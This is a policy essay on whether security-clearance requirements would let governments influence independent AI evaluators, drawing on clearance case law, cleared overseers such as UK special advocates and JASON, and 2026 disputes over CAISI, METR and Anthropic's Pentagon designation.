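| Keeps her clearance but decides she has no need to know | Probably not, though AI overseers haven't tested this |

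Even if Zaid won completely, the government could still try to revoke his clearance again. It has told Judge Ali that it will obey his injunction but hasn't ruled out another revocation for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*. If an adjudicator then carried out a proper review and found a problem, Zaid would have a much weaker case in court.

A case about dismissals supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the federal appeals court that covers Virginia ruled for intelligence officers the government had tried to dismiss over temporary diversity work. Law&Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* reports that the judges required the agencies to follow their own rules on reassignment and appeals, even though the order had come from the top. But the judges accepted that the officers had no right to keep their jobs.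 In August the government asked the full court to reconsider (Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*).

An AI overseer also couldn't use all of Zaid's arguments. The right to choose a lawyer wouldn't help her, because a lab or a member of the public has no equivalent right to choose an evaluator. Her due process claim would be weaker if the agency acted quietly, because Zaid had to show both that the revocation blocked his career and that officials had stigmatised him in public. The president had called him a "sleazeball", which helped him show the stigma. A form letter to an unknown evaluator might damage her work as much without giving her a due process claim.

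A cleared evaluator might publish an unclassified article arguing that the government's cyber benchmark misses an important danger. If the president puts her on a list of enemies the next week, she has a decent legal case. If her agency opens a review of her contacts abroad and rules against her six months later, she can get a hearing or an internal appeal but has little hope in court. If officials simply tell her the project no longer needs her, she may have no decision to appeal, because the review rights in Executive Order 12968 concern eligibility for access to classified information.

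### Five ways to influence a cleared overseer

Revocation gets the most attention, but a clearing authority has other ways to influence people. The evidence for them varies a lot:

| Method | What is documented | What is inferred for AI overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The loyalty programmes barred people for their associations | Officials could refuse a critic on other grounds |
| Delay | Condon gave up after repeated reviews | An agency could slow a case until an evaluation ends |
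| Revocation | Oppenheimer, Zaid and the law firms | An agency could remove an overseer after an unwelcome report |
| Review before publication | Courts enforce it, and officials have faced accusations of abusing it | An agency could cut or hold up findings |
| The holder's own caution | Resignations in the 1950s and law firms' deals in 2025 | Overseers might soften reports without any threat |

Prepublication review affects people who keep their clearances. Anyone with access to compartmented intelligence signs an agreement to submit related writing for review, and the duty continues after they leave the job. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he published without approval, even though the government didn't claim in the case that the book contained classified information.

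Prepublication review can also become political. In 2020 the career official who reviewed John Bolton's memoir concluded that it no longer contained classified information, but White House officials ordered another review. The career official later alleged, through her lawyer, that political appointees had interfered to stop publication. A judge refused to block the book, but by then copies had gone out across the country. An evaluator's report on an AI model that is about to launch could lose most of its value if a review delayed it by a few weeks.

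Self-censorship is the hardest to measure because it leaves little evidence. The best recent example is the law firms that settled with Trump instead of fighting him in court. Ten firms made deals with the White House and together promised about $1 billion in free legal work, according to CBS News' *Law firm that reached deal with Trump has provided nearly $12 million*. Trump had signed an order against one of them, Paul Weiss, and withdrew it after the firm made its deal, but most of the others settled before he had issued any order against them. Kirkland & Ellis, one of those others, told Congress that it had provided more than 6,000 hours of work for the administration.

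The deals show that a threat against a few organisations can change how others behave. They don't show what the threat to clearances achieved on its own, because the orders also threatened access to buildings and clients' contracts. Kirkland & Ellis said that it had turned down several of the administration's requests without reprisal. Knezevich (2026) reports in *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals* that a judge has ordered the White House to hand over records about the orders and the deals, so more evidence may be coming.

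An overseer will probably be more cautious if she has more to lose from a revocation. Oppenheimer kept his job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study, which didn't require a clearance, whereas Greene lost his profession. An academic who does classified evaluations for one month a year can risk a revocation more easily than someone whose employer bills the government for every hour of her cleared work.

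None of this is evidence that the government has used a clearance against an AI evaluator. The private evaluators now at work in labs have no publicly known clearance requirement, so officials have had little opportunity. (They have other ways to influence who checks AI labs, including the removal of officials.)

### The government's case for deference

The government has a good argument for keeping clearance decisions away from judges. Leaking some secrets is dangerous, and even scientists with excellent references can be spies. Klaus Fuchs worked at Los Alamos and gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the atomic bomb. His confession in 1950 explains much of the fear around Oppenheimer's hearing, though it doesn't excuse how the Atomic Energy Commission ran it.

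Wrongly restoring access can also do more harm than wrongly refusing it. An honest evaluator who is wrongly refused loses work, but if a court wrongly restores a spy's access, the damage may be permanent, and the agency has to share secrets with someone it distrusts. Adjudicators have to act on suspicion, which courts usually try to avoid. A judge who required proof that someone would leak secrets would almost never find enough.

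Letting people sue whenever they allege a bad motive could also undo *Egan*'s limits on judicial review, because nearly anyone who loses a clearance can allege one. In *Mowery* (2022), the CIA stopped processing a man for a post after a psychological evaluation, and he claimed religious discrimination. The appeals court dismissed the case because it couldn't rule on his claim without judging the CIA's assessment of his reliability. The dismissal may have been unfair to him if his claim was true, but a judge probably couldn't have tested the claim without second-guessing the psychologists.

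Ordinary problems explain most clearance denials and revocations. Financial problems were by far the most common concern in the 2017 denials of contractors' staff. Kendall claims that the government has taken clearances away arbitrarily in more than 100 cases, often for political reasons. Even if he is right, that is few compared with the 1,810 denials and revocations that one agency recorded in fiscal 2021.

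These arguments rely on deference to experts, so they are strongest when a trained adjudicator has studied a person's file. They give very little support to a president's list drawn up without one. Political revocations are few, but they may still discourage criticism. A cleared evaluator who is about to publish a finding that embarrasses the government is more likely to think about Zaid and Kendall than about a contractor who lost his clearance over unpaid debts.

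## Whether cleared outsiders still challenge governments

A government's hold over the people it clears would matter less if they opposed it anyway, and some do. Lawyers, scientists and members of watchdog bodies have needed clearances for their work and have still told governments that they were wrong. These five groups have long enough records to examine:

| Overseer | Who chose them | Who cleared them | What they could publish | What they found or changed |
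|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers for Guantanamo detainees | Detainees, families and legal groups; the military for some | US executive branch | Unclassified material; clients' words only after government review | Won detainees the right to a court hearing, then many individual cases |
| Outside advisers to the US surveillance court | The court's judges | US executive branch | Only what the government declassifies | Helped to make the FBI record its searches for Americans |
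| UK special advocates | The Attorney General | UK government | Unclassified criticism, after government review | Exposed faults in secret evidence and in the system itself |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The US president, with the Senate's consent | US executive branch | Unclassified reports | Concluded that the bulk collection of telephone records was unlawful |
| JASON, a group of scientific advisers | Its own members | US executive branch | Only what the sponsoring agency releases | Helped to stop a new nuclear warhead |

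The executive vetted the overseers in all five cases, so a government clearance doesn't rule out opposition to that government. But some of these overseers found it much easier than others to object, keep their jobs afterwards and tell the public what they had found.

### Lawyers for Guantanamo detainees

In *Rasul v. Bush* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled that prisoners at the US naval base in Guantanamo Bay could challenge their detention in American courts. Hundreds of lawyers took on their cases, mostly without pay. A court order required them to get a clearance before visiting a client or reading classified evidence. They had to treat whatever a client told them as classified until a government team had reviewed it, and they couldn't show him the classified evidence against him.

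Lawyers with security clearances still fought hard for Guantánamo detainees. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), they persuaded the Supreme Court that detainees had a constitutional right to have a judge review their detention. Uncleared lawyers could have argued that point, since it was a question of law. Clearances mattered more in the individual cases, where much of the evidence was secret. In *Parhat v. Gates* (2008), lawyers for a Uighur detainee challenged intelligence documents that repeated the same claims about him without identifying a source. The appeals court agreed that repetition didn't make the claims reliable, and it threw out the military's finding that he was an enemy combatant.

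Over the next two years, judges ruled for detainees in more than half of the cases they decided. From 2010, the appeals court told judges to give the government's evidence more weight, and detainees rarely won after that.

A judge also gave the lawyers some protection from the agency that controlled their access. In 2012, the government wanted lawyers whose clients no longer had active cases to sign an agreement giving the base's commander much more power over visits. Chief Judge Royce Lamberth rejected this and kept the court's own rules in force. *Egan* would have made it hard for him to overrule a decision about a particular lawyer's clearance, but he could still protect the terms on which cleared lawyers worked.

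Military defence lawyers were more exposed. The navy lawyer Charles Swift represented Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's former driver. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), Hamdan's legal team persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down the military commissions due to try him. About two weeks later, Swift learned that the navy had passed him over for promotion, and its rules therefore required him to retire. Nobody has proved that the case was the reason, but other military lawyers would have noticed what happened to him when deciding how hard to fight for their own clients.

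Civilian lawyers for Guantánamo detainees relied on other clients for their income. In January 2007 a Pentagon official, Charles Stimson, suggested that companies might stop hiring firms that represented detainees. The legal profession condemned him, and he resigned within weeks. Pressure on law firms' business worked much better in 2025, when several firms made deals with the White House.

### Special advocates in British courts

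The British government can ask a court to consider evidence that the other party isn't allowed to see. A special advocate, a barrister with Developed Vetting, then represents the excluded party's interests in the closed hearing. The UK Government's *The Government response to the independent report* acknowledges that after reading the secret material, the advocate can't discuss the case with that party without permission.

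In 2006, an advocate who happened to be acting in two terrorism cases noticed that the government's secret evidence about a forged passport in one case contradicted its secret evidence about the same passport in the other. Neither of the parties excluded from seeing that evidence could have noticed the contradiction.

Special advocates look like a good example of state-dependent overseers. The Attorney General, who is the government's senior law officer, recruits and appoints them, according to McCullough (2024), himself a special advocate. The government also vets them. Yet they have criticised the system in public for years:

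- In 2012, they argued that ministers had not made the case for extending closed hearings to most other civil litigation, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Government has still not made case for “inherently unfair” secret trials* (2012) records. Parliament extended them anyway in the Justice and Security Act 2013.
- In 2021, 33 advocates sent a joint critique to the official review of the Act. Between them they had worked on every case that used its procedures.
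- In April 2024, 25 advocates, most of those in practice, told the Attorney General that they would accept no new appointments until the government fixed the system.

Their main complaint in 2024 was a lack of support, especially in Northern Ireland, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024). Their pay rates had not changed since 2001, and they lacked the searchable database of earlier secret judgments that the government had promised while Parliament was debating the Act.

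Sir Duncan Ouseley, the retired judge who carried out the review, agreed with much of this in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). He found a library of secret judgments in London that no advocate, government lawyer or judge had ever used. But the government's lawyers apparently had no searchable database either, so he wasn't convinced that lacking one had put the advocates at a real disadvantage. He also rejected another respondent's complaint that judges were too ready to accept the government's reasons for secrecy. His terms of reference excluded the question of whether closed hearings should exist at all.

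The advocates can't publish freely. On 8 June, they asked for permission to release their 2021 critique, and they got it on 24 June, six days before the review's deadline, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021). They also said they had faced objections to taking part in public debate. The government's submission to the review was still unpublished that December, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021).

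This dissent has achieved fairly little. The UK Government took 18 months to respond to Ouseley's report and rejected four of his 20 recommendations. McCullough says that almost every advocate then signed a letter of protest. The government did adopt a recommendation to report on whether courts have enough vetted staff, and it now says in its annual report on closed hearings that they have enough.

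A special advocate also has to be admitted to the closed hearings. In November 2025, the chair of the inquiry into the 1998 Omagh bombing refused to allow special advocates at its closed hearings. Irish Legal News' *NI High Court* reports on the failed attempt to get them admitted. The inquiry was examining whether the British authorities could have prevented the bombing.

### Advisers to the US surveillance court

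The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves surveillance for intelligence purposes, usually after hearing only from the government. Since 2015, it has been able to appoint outside advisers (amici curiae, or "friends of the court"). It must appoint one if a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless the judges consider that inappropriate, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

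The judges choose a pool of advisers, but only from people eligible for access to classified information, so an agency could block a judge's preferred candidate by refusing a clearance.

The advisers have won at least one important argument. In 2018, they told the court that the FBI wasn't keeping proper records of its searches for Americans in data collected by targeting foreigners. The court agreed, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review largely upheld the decision in 2019, and the FBI changed its procedures.

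But an adviser can't choose to join a case, has no client to complain about poor work, and can't publish a classified brief. When the court appointed its first adviser, a defence lawyer known for representing accused spies, The Intercept (2015) noted that the judges didn't necessarily have to share classified information with him.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists a pool of ten people with fairly similar backgrounds: four lawyers at private firms, four technologists, a law professor and the co-founder of a consultancy. None currently works for a civil liberties group. But the professor, Laura Donohue, who has been in the pool since 2015, has written a book arguing that modern surveillance breaks constitutional limits.

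The choice of advisers has also become a political issue. In February 2026, the court added Jennifer Daskal, who once worked for Human Rights Watch and later had ties to the Biden administration's short-lived disinformation board. Republican lawmakers called her appointment "insane", according to Fox News, but she remains on the court's list. A surveillance bill before the U.S. Congress (2026) has a section titled "Amicus curiae designation reform", so how judges choose advisers could change.

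### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews US counterterrorism programmes. Congress changed the board's structure, which makes it an unusually good test of whether independence matters.

The original board was part of the president's office. In 2007, White House staff made more than 200 changes to the board's first report to Congress, and Lanny Davis, the only Democratic member, resigned in protest. Congress then made the board an independent agency with five members serving six-year terms, no more than three of them from the same party.

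In January 2014, the new board published a report on the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. Three of its five members concluded that the law the government relied on didn't authorise the programme, and recommended ending it. They had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The other two members disagreed about the law. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

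The report challenged the government, but the board investigated the programme only after Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor with a clearance, leaked its existence to journalists in June 2013. The board's findings would probably have had much less effect if the public had never heard of the programme.

In January 2025, officials asked the board's three Democratic members to resign, then fired them without giving a reason. This left one Republican and no quorum, according to Midpage. The government did not need to revoke anyone's clearance to remove them. Two of the fired members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued.

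In May 2025, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the firings of Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board were illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). He based his ruling on a protection from removal that he found implied in the board's structure (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). The Justice Department argued on appeal that Congress had written no clear limit on removal into the law (MLex, *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal*, 2025).

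The members lost their jobs again that summer when the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended Walton's order, reasoning that the public suffers when a judge wrongly shields a president's appointees from his control. This is a serious argument, since voters can hold a president responsible for an agency only if he can direct it. But it leaves very little room for an executive-branch watchdog that the president can't fire.

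A year later, the Supreme Court allowed presidents to fire most heads of independent agencies at will, with a narrow exception for the Federal Reserve, according to Bracewell (2026). Felten's term would have ended by January 2026 anyway. LeBlanc's runs until January 2028, but the ruling makes it very unlikely that a judge could reinstate him. Even if Congress added explicit protection against removal to the law, it might not help.

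### JASON

JASON is a group of scientists, mostly academics, who spend part of each summer answering technical questions for US government agencies. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) describes 30 to 40 members, all with Top Secret clearances. JASON chooses its own members, which is very unusual for a body that does classified work.

That freedom has put JASON's funding at risk. In late 2001 DARPA, a Pentagon research agency that provided nearly half of JASON's budget, insisted that the group admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON's members decided that the three weren't good enough and refused, and DARPA cancelled the contract. A DARPA spokesperson instead said that the group had too many physicists and couldn't adapt to the post-cold-war world, according to Physics Today. A more senior Pentagon office then gave JASON a new contract.

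The Pentagon tried to let JASON's contract lapse in 2019, although Finkbeiner had thought in 2011 that the group's position was secure. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) saw the attempt as part of a wider effort by agencies to limit independent advice. That December, Congress ordered the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with the group.

JASON's advice has sometimes contradicted what officials wanted. One of its studies helped defeat the George W. Bush administration's plan for a new nuclear warhead. Another, in 1995, concluded that scientists could judge the reliability of nuclear weapons without testing them. Finkbeiner credits that study with allowing President Clinton to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests.

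Even so, JASON mostly answers questions that agencies choose to ask, and it avoids policy. It can tell an agency that it's wrong, but the agency largely decides who else sees the findings. Between half and three-quarters of JASON's studies are classified. In 1967, some members wrote a secret report against using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but the public couldn't read it until 2002, as POGO recounts. The Department of Agriculture refused to release even an unclassified JASON report about crop production.

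### Why members of Congress need no clearance

Members of Congress can see classified information because of the office they hold. The Constitution sets the qualifications for that office, and a clearance isn't one of them. If agencies could vet members, a president could decide which of them were allowed to oversee him.

Unlike members of Congress, their staff need security clearances, which executive agencies grant. Staff aren't elected, so a senator can replace an aide who fails vetting without overriding the voters' choice.

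Even with the exemption, agencies control what members see, and they brief only a few congressional leaders on the most sensitive operations. Members can also find it hard to act on what they learn. Senator Ron Wyden knew about the bulk collection of telephone records well before Snowden's leak. In 2011, he warned that Americans would be angry when they found out how the government had secretly interpreted the law, but he didn't reveal what it was doing. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, but they can still lose a committee seat or face discipline from their colleagues.

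Cleared staff can seriously challenge the executive branch when Congress backs them. Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee spent years reading CIA records for a report on the agency's detention and interrogation programme. During that work, CIA employees searched the staff's computer files, and a CIA lawyer referred the staff to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, which the department declined to pursue. In December 2014, the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, which accused the CIA of brutality and of misleading the government about whether its methods worked. Executive agencies had cleared these staff, but senators employed them and published the summary of their work. The full report, of more than 6,000 pages, is still secret.

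### Who is missing from this record

These examples probably make clearances look safer than they are. We know about the detainees' lawyers who got clearances and won, but not about those who failed vetting or never applied. If a court adviser softened a classified brief to protect her career, outsiders would see no evidence of it. Some successful challenges must also be secret, which would bias the record in the other direction, but the two errors are unlikely to cancel out.

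None of these overseers examined a private AI lab, either. They mostly challenged the government that had cleared them. An AI evaluator's findings would mainly be about a company, and officials might not care about them or might even welcome them. The comparison fits best when criticism of a lab would also embarrass the government, for example because a department already relies on the lab's model.

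### What kept overseers adversarial

With so few cases, it's hard to separate the conditions that helped people stay independent. Some of the best evidence is for **an income that doesn't depend on the clearance**. Special advocates could refuse new appointments because they had other work. JASON's members earned $850 a day in 2004 but could have made ten times as much in industry, and most had university posts. Swift challenged the government without this protection, so it isn't necessary, but few people would do their job if it meant ending their career.

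A **professional duty to a client** also seems to matter a lot. A defence lawyer who goes easy on the government is failing at her job, and her client and colleagues may notice. Special advocates have a weaker duty because they can't freely consult the person whose interests they represent, but they still have a side to argue. The surveillance court's advisers and JASON's scientists can be just as honest, but no one is entitled to demand that they keep challenging the government.

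**Appointment by another branch** has mattered less than support from another branch once a dispute begins. The Attorney General appoints special advocates, yet they have been some of the most persistent critics here. In other disputes, Lamberth protected the detainees' lawyers, senators stood by their staff and Congress rescued JASON.

The case for secure tenure comes mainly from the oversight board. After Congress moved it out of the president's office, the board was able to publish a damaging report in 2014, but it later lost its quorum when the president fired three members. Fixed terms worked as long as presidents respected them. An overseer whose contract a court would enforce might now be harder to remove than a member of a US independent agency.

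A right to publish did more to give overseers' criticism influence than to make them critical. JASON's 1967 report and the oversight board's 2014 report both opposed what powerful people in government wanted, but only the board's entered public debate while the policy was still in dispute. Special advocates couldn't disclose the secret evidence, but they could publicly criticize how the system worked. A right to publish needs a deadline for the government's security review, because the advocates' 16-day wait in 2021 nearly used up the time they had left.

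## How governments influence who checks AI labs now

In 2026 the US government replaced the head of its AI testing centre within days of choosing him, stopped most of the centre's public reports and claimed a say in which organisations get early access to the most capable models. There is no public sign that it denied or revoked a security clearance to do any of this. How much a clearance requirement would add to the government's influence depends on which overseers officials can already influence without one.

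### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISSI, then called CAISI. Within a week the department had chosen someone else.

Press reports and the Commerce Department disagree about what happened to Burns. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in to remove him four days into his tenure, which observers attributed partly to its antipathy toward Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department decided to go in a different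 direction. It chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office during Trump's first term.

The accounts differ on whether Burns had started work and on who made the decision. But the department didn't say why it changed direction, so its account doesn't contradict the reports about Anthropic.

Governments normally choose who runs their agencies, and officials had a reasonable cause for caution about Burns, who would have been testing models from his former employer, Anthropic. They could have addressed that conflict of interest by keeping him out of Anthropic's evaluations. The Post's account, as MeriTalk relays it, is consistent with either concern about the conflict or hostility to the company, while Transformer's account points to hostility.

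Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026), though NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the administration didn't disclose why he left. Arvind Raman, the head of the centre's parent institute, became acting director, and the department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. It still hadn't done so by early November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

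### Fewer public reports and closer ties to the White House

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The centre could keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman said that many agencies contribute to Trump's AI agenda but didn't explain the pause.

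Politicians from both parties objected. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible, because outside researchers build on it. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department in his *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI* (2026) to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the block on reports and the removal of a web page about the centre's testing agreements with AI companies. He also complained that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump had told it to study the subject in his AI Action Plan.

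The centre still published some work during the pause. Khanna's letter cites a July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that the centre published with the UK AI Security Institute. But in November the Associated Press said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

The centre's chain of command also changed. On 12 October, The Information reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November, two former officials who asked for anonymity told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

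Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please AI companies. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and money, both of which it lacks. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, yet had little influence over the decision. NDTV adds that the White House left the centre off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a cybersecurity initiative it launched in July. A testing centre that the president listens to might do more good than one whose reports nobody in government reads, but if it never published its advice, outsiders would have no way to tell.

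The centre's staff work for the government, so officials managed all of this through ordinary hiring and supervision. Officials would gain almost nothing from a clearance rule in this case.

### Who counts as a trusted partner

Executive Order 14409 also gives officials a role in private companies' decisions. Under the text in the Federal Register, developers can work with the government "to select trusted partners" that will get early access to covered frontier models. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and creates no rights enforceable in court, so an organisation left off the list has no obvious way to appeal. According to an August opinion article in Tech Policy Press, roughly 100 organisations had approved access, and the criteria had still not been published.

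Officials do have a decent reason to be involved. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that, according to the White House, Anthropic had made its Mythos model available to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to the company said that the case involved a global telecoms company, and that Anthropic withdrew the access without having to be threatened. An intelligence agency may well know more than a lab about who is behind a customer. That would justify officials checking the list for foreign ties, but not keeping the criteria secret.

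The example shows that officials are willing to help decide who sees an unreleased model without saying how they decide. It doesn't show that the government chooses auditors, or that it would choose them for their politics, because trusted partners aren't auditors. A bank or a hospital gets early access to find and fix security flaws in its own systems, and it has no duty to tell anyone whether the lab's safety claims are true.

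The order doesn't define "trusted partner", so a lab could count outside evaluators as partners. Officials would then have a say in who the evaluators were, and the evaluators would start work only after the government's 30-day preview. There is no public evidence that any lab has read the order this way.

### The objections to METR

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out evaluators over their ties to effective altruism and to the companies they would police. Those evaluators include people at METR, which helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

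**The political objection** is that an evaluator who expects AI to be catastrophic might exaggerate a model's dangers or design tests that favour strict regulation. The administration has viewed other outsiders in political terms. When Anthropic enlisted a cybersecurity expert during the dispute over its models in June, the administration viewed the expert as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. Axios reported no action against the expert, so this is weak evidence of how officials would treat an evaluator, but it suggests that politics could affect whose findings officials believe.

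**The conflict-of-interest objection** is that evaluators' personal or professional ties to a lab could make them go easy on it. One of the lead outside investigators of the break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

The two objections imply opposite mistakes, so a critic who makes both should be able to say whether METR's reports are too harsh or too soft, and on which points.

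METR told Curi that it doesn't take funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The funding answer matters a lot because an evaluator that depends on a lab's fees has a reason to please it, but it doesn't address personal links. The answer about timing is only partly reassuring because it doesn't rule out that people discussed the appointment during the investigation. AI companies and safety officials also point out that the field has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to evaluating models. They're right, but in such a small field, readers of a report also need to know about personal ties, such as marriages, among the people involved.

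Neither of METR's replies addresses effective altruism, and it isn't clear that METR has to. Believing that AI is dangerous isn't a conflict of interest, and neither is believing that it's safe. If either belief disqualified people, very few knowledgeable evaluators would be left.

A clearance wouldn't settle either objection. The SEAD 4 guidelines cover relatives abroad, but they don't treat a spouse on the board of an American AI company as a concern, or effective altruism as disloyalty. A clearance rule could, however, move the work to other organisations. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that already evaluates AI systems for clients. A firm like that has plenty of cleared staff, so it could meet the rule much more easily than METR could, but it also earns most of its money from the government.

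So far the criticism hasn't kept METR out. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR in November, two months after Curi's article, and didn't need the government's permission.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The administration has also used a security label against a lab. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier lab to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon told its contractors not to use Anthropic's products in Pentagon work.

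Anthropic sued over both designations and got opposite results:

- In August a federal court in California set aside one designation. The law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that enforcing contract terms in good faith was neither. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
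- On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Its law covers "any person" who may manipulate a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted. The test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the ruling.

The government needed only one win to keep its restrictions on defence work. They remain in force, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The company asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in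 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic is one of the companies under scrutiny, not an overseer, and a customer can reasonably drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes. The designation also doesn't stop anyone from auditing Anthropic. The case matters for overseers because, once a policy disagreement had become a security finding, whether that finding survived depended heavily on the wording of the law the government had used.

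Anthropic says that Hegseth bypassed its right to notice and a chance to respond. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues in its petition that the majority treated such failings as harmless because a proper process wouldn't have changed his decision. That should worry overseers with security clearances, because Mark Zaid's win in the trial court also rested on a missing procedure, and the appeal in his case is before the same circuit.

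### How the UK and the EU choose

The UK AI Security Institute has links to the intelligence services. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer. The institute has no regulatory powers, yet it has kept publishing, including technical guidance on evaluation gaps, which *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) covered in October. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's model documents, Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to the institute and none credited to CAISI, its US counterpart.

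Money explains some of this. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding by Transformer's count, and about eight times by the Associated Press's, which leaves out a loan. Politics may also play a part, because most of the labs the institute tests are American, so a bad result rarely embarrasses the British government. The institute's record shows that a testing body can have close ties to a security service and still publish its findings, but nobody knows whether it could do so if a British minister wanted a finding suppressed.

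The EU relies more on published law. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the American order's classified threshold. Article 68 requires the experts to have technical expertise, be independent of any AI provider, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively, but it doesn't list a security clearance.

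The European Commission, a public authority, still chooses the experts who check the labs, and it could interpret "independence" strictly or loosely. But an expert it rejects can at least argue about whether she is independent, which is the right question. The criteria would justify looking into an evaluator whose spouse sits on a lab's board, but would give the Commission little basis for objecting to her interest in effective altruism.

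European experts may struggle to use their powers. RUSI reports that labs are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, and that the EU's code of practice does not define the "appropriate access" it calls for.

### What a clearance requirement would add

One could reasonably conclude from the American events that a clearance requirement would change little, since officials already get their way without one. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration is pushing to treat model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. If he is right, the change people fear from clearances has already begun.

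This argument works much better for some overseers than for others:

| Overseer | Who can keep them out now | What a US clearance rule would add |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's staff | The Commerce Department and the White House | Very little |
| Trusted partners with early access | Labs and officials together | A formal reason for refusal |
| Private evaluators such as METR | Mainly the lab | A government veto |
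| British and other foreign evaluators | The lab, and US officials through export controls | Exclusion in most cases, because they aren't citizens |

A security clearance requirement would give officials a power over private evaluators that they don't have now. Officials can complain about METR or pressure OpenAI, but OpenAI decides who evaluates its models.

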